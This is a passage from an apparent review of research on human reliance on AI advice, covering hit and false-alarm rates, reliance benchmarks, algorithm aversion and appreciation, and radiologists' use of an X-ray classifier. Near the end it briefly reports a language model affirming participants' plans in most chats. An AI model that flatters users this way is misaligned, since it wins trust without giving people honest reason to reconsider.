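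The switching rate doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. **Under-reliance** means rejecting correct machine input, and **over-reliance** means accepting wrong machine input. Someone who switches on a third of disagreements could often be making either mistake. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. If people never abandon an answer that matches the machine's, only the disagreements matter.

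In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyse cases where advice contradicts a person's first answer. They use signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. In these cases, the *hit rate* (HR) is the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and the *false-alarm rate* (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts.

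These two rates are enough to work out how accurate an advised person will be. Let p_H be her accuracy alone and p_A the machine's, with independent errors. She can end up with the right answer in three ways:

- She and the machine are both right, which has probability p_H × p_A.
- She is right, the machine is wrong, and she rejects its advice: p_H × (1 − p_A) × (1 − FAR).
- She is wrong, the machine is right, and she accepts its advice: (1 − p_H) × p_A × HR.

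If both are wrong, they have given the same wrong answer, so she has no reason to change hers. Her accuracy is the sum of the three terms.

Suppose the person in the running example accepts 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, the average rates that Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. Then her accuracy is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.34 = 0.560 + 0.112 + 0.082 = 75.4%.

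The aid has raised her accuracy by about five points, but it is still nearly five points below the aid's 80%. In a hundred questions, she disagrees with the aid on 38, switches to its answer on 11 of those and keeps her own on 27. The aid is right on about 16 of those 27, so on average she would have done better to switch.

### Discrimination and response bias

A low hit rate can have two causes. She may be unable to recognise correct advice, or she may be reluctant to accept any advice at all. **Discrimination**, written d′, is her ability to tell correct machine input from wrong input. **Response bias**, written c, is her general readiness to accept or reject it, whatever its quality. The formulas are

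d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR) and c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)],

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and lower rates become negative. If d′ is zero, she accepts wrong advice exactly as often as correct advice. A positive c means that she leans towards rejecting advice, and a negative c that she leans towards accepting it.

Her rates of 34% and 20% convert to −0.41 and −0.84. Her d′ is therefore about 0.43, which is weak discrimination, and her c is about 0.63, a marked reluctance. The formulas also give the results for other people with the same accuracy of their own and the same aid:

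| Person | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 0% | 0% | – | – | 70% |
| Running example | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 | 75.4% |
| Always accepts | 100% | 100% | – | – | 80% |
| Same d′, best possible c | 93% | 85% | 0.43 | −1.26 | 80.4% |
| Follows herself only when sure | 83% | 36% | 1.33 | −0.30 | 85% |

The last row shows the person from earlier who is right on 90% of the questions she feels sure about and guesses on the rest. In the fourth row, someone with a d′ of 0.43 could gain five points by accepting much more of the advice, even with no better judgement about which advice to believe. If she stayed as reluctant to accept it as she is now, she would need a d′ of about 1.17 to do as well as the aid. When a machine is clearly more accurate than a person, readiness to accept its advice can make up for poor discrimination, but only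 better discrimination can make the person far more accurate than the machine.

Both numbers can mislead when they are calculated from a group's average rates. If one person accepts 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, and another accepts 93% and 85%, each has a d′ of about 0.43. Their average rates are 63% and 53%, which give a d′ of 0.28. Averaging makes both people look worse at judging advice than they are, because they differ in how readily they accept it.

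Another difficulty is that in many experiments, participants never give a first answer. In four of the ten datasets, some participants worked alone and others worked with AI from the start, so Berger and colleagues had to infer the rates. For each case, they divided the difference between the two groups' answers by the share of the unaided group who disagreed with the AI. If the advised group had moved away from the AI, they set the rate to zero. This method applies the judge–advisor formula to groups and has the same problem with truncation.

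### When a low weight is right

Calling a weight too low assumes we know the right weight. When two independent estimates are equally precise, the best combination gives each a weight of 0.5, which is why 0.2 or 0.3 looks so low. But if the machine is only half as precise as the person, its estimate should get a weight of one third. If, in addition, she already has two thirds of the machine's evidence, the right weight falls to 0.2. If she has already taken into account everything the machine used, the right weight is zero. She would then be correct to ignore the machine, but would get the lowest possible score in a judge–advisor experiment.

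Counting hits and false alarms on yes/no questions has a similar limitation, because it scores each decision by its outcome. The person in the last row of the table accepts 36% of the wrong advice that contradicts her. This is over-reliance by definition, but she accepts the advice only when she is guessing and the aid has an 80% chance of being right, so she couldn't have done better with what she knew.

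Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that judging reliance by outcomes can lead to contradictory conclusions. If a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, it seems that the person should have relied on the AI more. Yet when researchers in several such studies counted mistakes, they found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that the person should have relied on the AI less.

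### A rational benchmark

Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks one of the two answers. They define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which someone chooses the AI's answer. A person relies too little on the AI if her level is below the rational decision-maker's, and too much if it is above. They then use four scores to separate the ways she can lose accuracy.

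The *rational baseline* is the better of always following the person and always following the AI, which gives 80% accuracy in the running example. The *rational benchmark* is what the rational decision-maker achieves by choosing case by case. A d′ above zero shows that the person has some idea when the advice is wrong, so in this version of the example she again knows whether she is sure or guessing. She is guessing in 25 of the 38 disagreements, and the aid is right in 20 of them. She is sure in the other 13, and the aid is right in only 4. The rational decision-maker accepts the advice in the first 25 and rejects it in the rest, which gives a reliance level of 66% and an accuracy of 85%.

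She scores 75.4%, with a reliance level of 29%. The remaining score, 76.6%, is what the rational decision-maker would get if it could accept only as much advice as she does. It would accept advice in 11 of the 25 cases in which she is guessing. The gap between 85% and 76.6% is her *reliance loss*, the accuracy she loses by relying on the aid too little. The gap between 76.6% and 75.4% is her *discrimination loss*, the accuracy she loses by accepting advice in the wrong cases.

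Another person accepts advice in 25 of the 38 disagreements but picks which 25 at random. She is also right 76.6% of the time. She accepts advice at the ideal rate, so she has no reliance loss, and the whole 8.4-point gap comes from poor discrimination. Encouraging her to trust the aid more would not help her, though it might help the woman in the running example.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one of them, run by Gagan Bansal and others in 2021, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve their results further, and Bansal's group suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that reliance was above the rational level, but found that the excess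 reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from people misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

Guo and colleagues also examined a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants were right 51% of the time on their own, barely above chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so even perfect use of the human and AI judgments would hardly have beaten the AI. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. Anyone could have made this calculation before recruiting participants to receive the AI's advice.

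In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who saw the AI's prediction immediately and people who first made their own. Measured against the benchmark, those who predicted first lost less through misplaced reliance and slightly more through poor discrimination.

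How the loss is divided between reliance and discrimination depends on which is corrected first, so the labels are easy to misread. The woman in the running example loses 9.6 points against the benchmark. Guo and colleagues' method corrects her discrimination first, at her present level of reliance. This attributes 1.2 points to discrimination and the other 8.4 to reliance. If we instead correct her reliance first, by giving her the best response bias for her present discrimination, as in the fourth row of the table, reliance accounts for 5.0 points and discrimination for 4.6. A large reliance loss therefore doesn't mean that she could recover all of it just by accepting more advice. Guo and colleagues expect that, in practice, reducing one kind of loss will usually affect the other.

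The benchmark is also hard to estimate. When every case is a different text or defendant, researchers have no repeated cases from which to learn how often the AI is right on cases of that kind. If they treat the observed outcomes as the whole truth, their rational decision-maker effectively knows each answer in advance, and people seem to miss chances that nobody could have taken. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark calculated this way as an upper bound. They obtain a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions hold with both. The framework does not yet cover numerical estimates, where a person can choose a value between her own and the machine's.

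### Information that nobody used

When discrimination loss is large, the method described earlier for estimating marginal value from records of past decisions can help identify what people should have noticed. It works for any recorded feature of a case as well as for machine input. If a feature adds a lot of information beyond what a person's decisions already contain, she did not make full use of it.

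Testing features one at a time can miss those that are useful only in combination. Suppose the correct answer is yes when two coins show different faces and no otherwise. Someone who sees one coin still has an even chance of being right, but someone who sees both is always right. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) accounts for such combinations with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among contributors. This method adds the features in every possible order and averages the gain from each one. If a person has been guessing, the first coin adds nothing to their accuracy and the second adds 50 percentage points. Each coin comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 25 points.

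This method was applied to an experiment in which people judged how likely a video was to be a deepfake, then saw a computer model's prediction and could revise their answer. Human labellers had marked seven features of each video, such as graininess, darkness and a flickering face. Of these features, a flickering face had the most unused value for people and the least for the model, so the model used a clue that people largely missed. Seeing the model's prediction helped somewhat, but people still left much more of the clue's value unused than the model did. An explanation that pointed out the flicker might help more than a percentage alone.

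The model did not use every feature better than people did. For example, people made better use of whether the video showed a person with dark skin. The method can find such gaps only in features that somebody has recorded.

### Trust questionnaires

Asking people how much they trust a machine is easier than tracking their decisions. Researchers in human factors usually define trust as the attitude that a machine will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust questionnaires typically ask people to rate statements about, for example, whether a system is reliable or whether they feel wary of it. The "trust" that Kong and colleagues estimated from ChatBench is a weight inferred from people's answers, not an attitude.

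Trust questionnaires are poor at predicting who will rely on a machine. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and how much people depended on automation, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. There are still good reasons to expect trust to influence behaviour. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review, argues that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand the machine fully.

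Trust in a machine is only part of what a person weighs when deciding whether to follow it. Someone who trusts an aid may still overrule it because she trusts her own judgment more, while a colleague who trusts it less may follow it because he finds the task hard. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists the accuracy of the automation, the difficulty of the task and previous experience alongside trust as influences on how much people depend on automation that is always present. A questionnaire about a system as a whole also can't show whether someone accepts its advice in the right cases. In the running example, the woman who rarely switches and the one who switches at random could give identical ratings, so the ratings would not show which of them needs encouragement and which needs help telling good advice from bad.

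## Whether people value the same advice differently when it comes from a machine

The aid in the running example is right 80% of the time. A colleague with the same record and equally independent errors would be worth as much to the person, so she should give their answers the same weight if she knew both records. Two well-known papers seem to disagree about what people do. One found *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than the human alternative. The other found *algorithm appreciation*, a tendency to follow advice more closely when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm. In both papers, an "algorithm" can be as simple as a formula or an average.

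### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) starts with the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives twenty minutes late. She thinks no more about it, but if her satnav had made the same mistake, she might stop using it.

In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer. They read the files of real business students and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Before the main task, one group made 15 forecasts and saw how far off they were, a second saw the model's results for 15 students, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They would earn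 a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although they would have earned an average of $1.78 with it, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts. They were also less confident in it. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly depended on which results they had seen.

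Some of this is reasonable, because the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and its forecasts were off by more than 20 percentiles on average. People who had expected better were right to lower their opinion of it. Those who saw only the model's mistakes also had nothing to compare them with. The group that saw both sets of forecasts is harder to excuse, though 15 cases are not many to judge by. In the running example, a person who answered 15 questions alongside her aid would see it outscore her only about two times in three. In the admissions experiment, 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets saw the model do better, which is also about two thirds. But even those 61 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

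In a second task, where the model's advantage was much easier to see, participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Their average error was nearly twice the model's, yet seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it. Among only those who saw the model do better, the effect was not statistically reliable in the experiment with 410 participants, but it was clear when Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,036.

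After seeing the model perform, people were on average about as confident in its forecasts as in the human forecasts, but most still chose the human. Apparently, most people will choose a model only if it seems better than a person.

Participants had to hand over all their paid forecasts to the model or none, so they could not take its forecast as advice and adjust it. The experiments therefore show how willing people are to delegate, not how much weight they give a machine's input when they make the decision themselves.

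### The same number with two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved their estimates towards advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The researchers told half of them that the number came from an algorithm and the other half that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm and 30% when they were told it came from other people.

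The gap was similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the dating task to 119 researchers, mostly from a society for the study of judgment and decision making, and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 0.11 less.

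People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, with 671 participants, the human advice was one randomly chosen person's estimate, while the algorithm combined the estimates of 314 people. According to the researchers, the best weight was 0.5 for the person's advice and 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they underweighted the algorithm by 0.66 and the person by only 0.26.

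### Errors, rivals and expertise

The two papers mostly describe people with different knowledge of the algorithm's performance. Logg's participants never found out how accurate the algorithm was. In Dietvorst's experiments, as Logg and colleagues point out, people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent between it and the human. People became averse to the model after they had watched it make mistakes. Later authors have often cited Dietvorst's 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, but the paper doesn't claim this.

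Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment is the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past results, and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. People were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger. Dietvorst's participants also bet on the model more often against another person than against themselves, although that comparison is between separate experiments.

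People also give too little weight to advice from other people, so an experiment that offers only a choice between one's own judgment and a machine's can't show how much of the resistance is specific to machines. If a doctor ignores a decision aid, we need to know whether she would have listened to a colleague who said the same thing before we can call it algorithm aversion.

Experience in the field may make people less receptive to advice from either a person or an algorithm. Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 301 online participants and 70 professionals in American national security. One question used the photograph, and the others asked for probabilities, such as the chance that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source,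 and their forecasts after algorithmic advice were less accurate than the online participants'.

This last result is tentative because the accuracy comparison rests on three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyberattack, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. The two groups also differed in more than expertise, since all but three of the professionals were men and they were older on average. The experiment is good evidence that the preference for algorithmic advice is not universal, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy professionals lose by ignoring it.

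### The kind of task

People might welcome a machine's sales forecast but refuse to let one choose their medical treatment. Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors examined such differences in *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task doesn't seem to need tailoring to the individual. To test this, coders rated every situation in the studies on both points, according to MIT Sloan.

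The usual measure of such a preference is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Positive values in the table mean that people preferred AI, and negative values mean that they preferred humans. The figures come from an analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* that leaves out eight extreme results. The last column shows the range in which the true effect in a new study would fall about 80% of the time.

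| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems necessary | Average *d* | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The averages fit the proposal well, and they hold when the researchers exclude studies below the median for quality. The data don't support the simpler idea that people like AI for analytical work and dislike it where emotions are involved. The researchers tested ratings of how analytical and how emotional each situation was, and no combination that included either rating predicted a preference for AI.

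But the ranges are wide. Even in the first row, where both conditions hold, a new study could easily find a mild preference for humans. The capability ratings also came from coders, and a study's participants may have seen the task differently.

The meta-analysis includes both classic papers but nothing published after 2022, so readers can learn little from it about how people respond to the language models they use now. In *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (*d* = −0.21). This preference varied with the kind of AI and the field, and they describe consumer resistance to AI as "rapidly evolving, and often an artifact of how researchers study it".

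An overall average like this depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study. For example, *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and Feng, 2026) found across 46 experiments that people generally preferred human staff, especially in luxury settings. People were often neutral about the AI but still tended not to choose it.

### Deciding whether to listen

The average weights of 0.45 for algorithmic advice and 0.30 for human advice don't show whether people moved further towards the algorithm's advice or just used it more often. The same averages would result if, for example, 75% of people used the algorithm's advice, 50% used the human's, and everyone who used the advice moved 60% of the way towards it.

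Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI*, separated these possibilities in experiments with more than 1,100 online workers. Participants looked at paintings, city photographs, comments from a web forum or census records, and answered questions such as which of two periods a painting came from. They answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, and could move it after seeing advice. The advice was an average of about 50 earlier participants' answers, with some random changes. Half the participants saw it with a picture of a person and half with a picture of a computer. The researchers told everyone that the source was 80% accurate.

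They counted a participant as "activated" if she moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length. This happened more often with the AI label on three of the four tasks:

| Task | Which source most people expected to do better | Moved after "human" advice | Moved after "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| City in a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income of a person in the census | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
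| Sarcasm in a comment | Human | 39.8% | 34.0% |

The exception was sarcasm, the one task at which participants expected people to outperform AI. Among participants who changed their answers, the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI advice in the size of the change. In what they call the *activation–integration model*, a person first decides whether to use the advice, and her belief about who is better at the task affects that decision. She then decides how far to change her answer, and the source no longer matters. The model resembles Himmelstein and Budescu's two stages, except that it counts full adoption and compromise together.

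Advice labeled as AI raised accuracy on the paintings by 11.8 percentage points, while the same advice labeled as human raised it by 7.1. On sarcasm, the gain was 3.3 points with either label.

Preferring one label can be rational, even though everyone was told that the source was 80% accurate. A participant might reasonably suspect that other people will misjudge the same paintings she does, while a computer will misjudge different ones. She would have been mistaken in this experiment, because all the advice came from people. Outside the laboratory, however, a label can indicate how much new evidence a source adds.

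The evidence is better for the first stage than for the second. Participants received the labels at random, so a difference in how many moved must be due to the label or to chance. The second comparison includes only people who moved, and the label affected who moved. Finding no difference between these two groups therefore doesn't show that the same person would integrate both kinds of advice alike.

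The role of prior beliefs also varied. It was similar in Britain, while in Asia the relationship was in the same direction but too weak to be statistically reliable. When Vodrahalli and colleagues told new participants that the advice on paintings was 65% or 95% accurate, the relationship disappeared in the 65% group and reversed in the 95% group. General beliefs about AI may matter less when people have a specific accuracy figure that seems very low or very high.

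The researchers also recruited 37 dermatologists to decide from photographs whether to take a sample of a skin lesion. This time the advice came from a real image classifier. The dermatologists changed about 30% of their responses whether the advice was labeled as human or machine, and accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% under both labels. More experienced dermatologists changed their answers less often. The sample is small, and the "human" advisor was an unnamed stranger, whereas dermatologists usually ask a colleague they know for a second opinion.

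### What people will pay for advice

Delegation experiments already involve a kind of price. In Dietvorst's first experiment, relying on oneself cost an average of 40 cents. Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021) asked for a price directly in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, which used an online game with 449 players.

Each player ran a lemonade stand for two weeks. Every morning she saw a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time and decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an advisor recommended a number, and she could accept it or keep her own. The advice was identical for everyone, but some players read that it came from a human expert and others that it came from an algorithm. Some players in the algorithm group also received a short explanation, for example that the algorithm used several years of data from lemonade stands or that it was 90%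 certain.

At first, 56% of players took the human expert's advice and 58% took the unexplained algorithm's. After several days of perfect recommendations, the algorithm was 16 points ahead. On the seventh day the advisor recommended ten cups and nobody bought any. The next day 54% of players followed the algorithm and 56% followed the human. Ben David and colleagues conclude that there was no algorithm aversion, and the algorithm never fell significantly behind. But it lost about 18 points more than the human expert did after the same mistake, as Dietvorst's account predicts, though it also had more followers before the mistake.

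Near the end of the game, the players learned that advice would no longer be free and said how much they would pay to keep receiving it. On average, they offered 1.005 coins for the algorithm's advice without an explanation and 1.774 coins, or 76.5% more, for its advice with one. A coin was worth two cents. The increase was statistically significant for the explanations that mentioned past data or certainty, and marginally significant for a longer one that also listed the player's own sales and market demand.

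The explanations changed the price of the advice but not its value, since the recommendations were the same. We can estimate that value from the rules of the game. A cup cost about half a coin to make and sold for one. A player who made the best use of the weather forecast would earn about 1.6 coins a day, and one who knew the exact demand would earn about 2.4. Perfect advice was therefore worth about 0.8 coins a day to a good player. With so little of the game left, 1.774 coins was probably too much for a good player to offer, though a player who used the forecast badly had more to gain.

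Which advisor people valued more also depended on whether value was measured by acceptance or by price. Once the advice was no longer free, 79% of players still took it from the unexplained algorithm, compared with 63% from the human expert. The average offer for the human's advice was, if anything, higher, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and trust.

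### Conversations with language models

In label experiments, the advice is usually a number, so researchers can change its stated source and keep everything else the same. A language model gives advice in sentences, so people may react to the way it writes as well as to the label.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied the advice's writing style and source label separately. They wrote three versions with the same facts, figures and recommendation. One used the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, one the structured style of a certified planner, and one the informal style of an online forum. The 285 American participants saw the advice with a correct label, a wrong label or no label.

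Participants rated the expert style higher than the AI style on nine of ten questions, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. The differences were small to medium (*d* = 0.20 to 0.47). The expert style also did better on eight of the ten questions when the advice had no label, so labels can't explain the whole gap. They did have some effect, since participants rated advice in the AI style as more suitable and of higher quality when it carried a human label. The researchers wrote all the texts themselves, so the results may not apply to what current models write. Participants also only reported what they would do.

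Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant, and a control group received no advice. The researchers analysed data from 572 people, including the human advisors.

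Participants rated the language model as much more rational (*d* = 0.98) and trustworthy (0.92) than the human advisors, and its advice as much more convincing (0.91). These effects are several times larger than the averages in the meta-analyses. But the average donation was £25.8 after talking to the model, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The data are consistent with the language model having no effect, but also with it lowering donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice, so the experiment can't rule out a modest influence.

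The human advisors were other participants with no special knowledge of charities. They wrote about 65 words each, while the model wrote 525 and gave more facts and reasons. These differences help to explain why the model did better than the humans here, while the AI style did worse than a financial planner's. Whether people rate a machine above a human depends a good deal on which human they compare it with. Only 64% of participants who talked to a person believed that they had, but the main results did not change when the analysis included only those who believed it.

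The high ratings may have had little effect on donations because the two kinds of advisor recommended almost the same thing. When they suggested an amount, the model averaged £36.7 and the humans £35.9. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it adapted to the person it was advising, and it affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors. Mostly agreeing with people can earn their trust while giving them little reason to change their minds, and participants found advisors of both kinds less manipulative when they seemed more agreeable.

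## What people do when the machine disagrees with them

The aid in the running example can improve the person's answers only when it disagrees with her. In experiments on such disagreements, people have made opposite mistakes. Radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that was more accurate than most of them, while people in a simulated drone war changed correct answers because of a robot that disagreed with them at random.

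### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions, using only the image.

The researchers separately varied whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's context, meaning vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. Context can resolve ambiguities in an image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, while cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

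Most of the radiologists (159) read a different set of 15 patients under each of the four combinations. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget what they had seen. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the standard. "Accuracy" here means agreement with those experts. A radiologist's error is the difference between the probability she reported and the experts' verdict, coded as 0 or 1. The average error was 0.22.

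The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a condition from patients without it. A statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own reports would have been better than 86% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but on average it brought the radiologists no closer to the experts' verdicts.

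Context reduced the error by 4.0%. The gain is small, and part of it may reflect a shared interpretation of the notes more than better diagnosis, because the experts had read the same notes. Still, it suggests that radiologists have useful information that this AI lacks.

The average effect of AI help was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. They also seemed to do worse with AI when they themselves had been confident that a condition was absent, but some of that may be chance. A radiologist who happens to report a very low probability on one reading will tend to report a higher one on another, with or without AI. Sorting cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, so the losses from unsure predictions are stronger evidence than the losses among confident radiologists.

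Radiologists spent about 4% longer on a case when they had the AI, so it probably didn't harm their decisions by discouraging them from looking further. The harm more likely came from how they combined its predictions with what they saw.

### How the radiologists combined the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a *Bayesian benchmark*, the probability that someone would reach by combining the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction correctly. They estimated it with a statistical model that predicted the experts' verdicts from the AI's output and from the reports radiologists had made without AI. They then described what the radiologists actually did with the formula

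log odds with AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from her own reading).

Someone who uses the AI perfectly gives full weight to her own evidence (d = 1) and to only what the AI adds to it (b = 1). The radiologists gave their own evidence nearly full weight (d = 0.88) and the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight (b = 0.26).

The consequences are easy to see in the running example. The person answers yes, with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and the aid answers no, with a ratio of 4. With the radiologists' weights, her odds on yes become

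(7/3)^0.88 ÷ 4^0.26 ≈ 1.47,

or about 60%, when the correct figure is 37%. She would keep her own answer in every disagreement, and the aid would have to be right about 95% of the time before she switched.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This is a form of correlation neglect, and it can shift a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI made some diagnoses worse, because a radiologist who adjusts her estimate too little, but always in the right direction, still ends up closer to the correct probability.

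Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 40% after reading the image, and the AI predicts 30%. She should probably lower her estimate, because the AI produced a lower probability from the same image. With the weights above, she instead raises it to about 47%, because 30% is twice the usual rate and so, taken alone, is evidence for the condition. In the experiment, radiologists raised their probabilities on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where the Bayesian benchmark would have lowered them.

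To test this explanation, the researchers sorted assessments by what ignoring the overlap should do to them:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Actual change in error with AI | Change with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

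The actual changes in error, weighted by how common they are, add up to about +0.002, which is why AI help appeared to have no effect. Perfect use of that help would have reduced the error by about 0.08, or roughly a third.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. That doesn't fit another possible explanation, which is that they fear being sued for a missed diagnosis and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them.

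It's less clear whether radiologists discount AI in particular or any outside opinion. *AI adoption by human experts* tests this in an experiment with primary care physicians, who received a diagnostic signal labeled as either an AI prediction or the result of a common dipstick test. The two were equally accurate, but physicians changed their beliefs 41% less after the AI prediction. About a third largely ignored the AI. Those who used it also showed correlation neglect when they saw a second signal that added nothing new.

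### What changed between versions of the radiology paper

Older figures from the radiology experiment are still in circulation. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) first reported results from 180 radiologists. They found that the AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists and that context reduced the error by 4.8%. They estimated b at 0.29 and d at 1.10, which meant that radiologists gave slightly too much weight to their own evidence. In the November 2025 revision, the sample had grown to 227 radiologists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, and the estimates were 0.26 and 0.87, which meant that they gave their own evidence slightly too little weight. The August 2026 version uses a different machine-learning method for the benchmark, which barely changes the estimates.

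The main conclusion is unchanged, but two parts of the argument are different. In 2023 the researchers wrote that AI help improved diagnoses when the AI was confident in either direction. They now claim this only for confident predictions that a condition is absent, since the AI rarely gave a high probability. The case for correlation neglect is also stronger. In 2023 it was only modestly ahead of its closest rival on the criterion for choosing between models, but the tests in the 2026 version clearly reject both alternatives.

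### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to a machine far too readily. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard a humanlike robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

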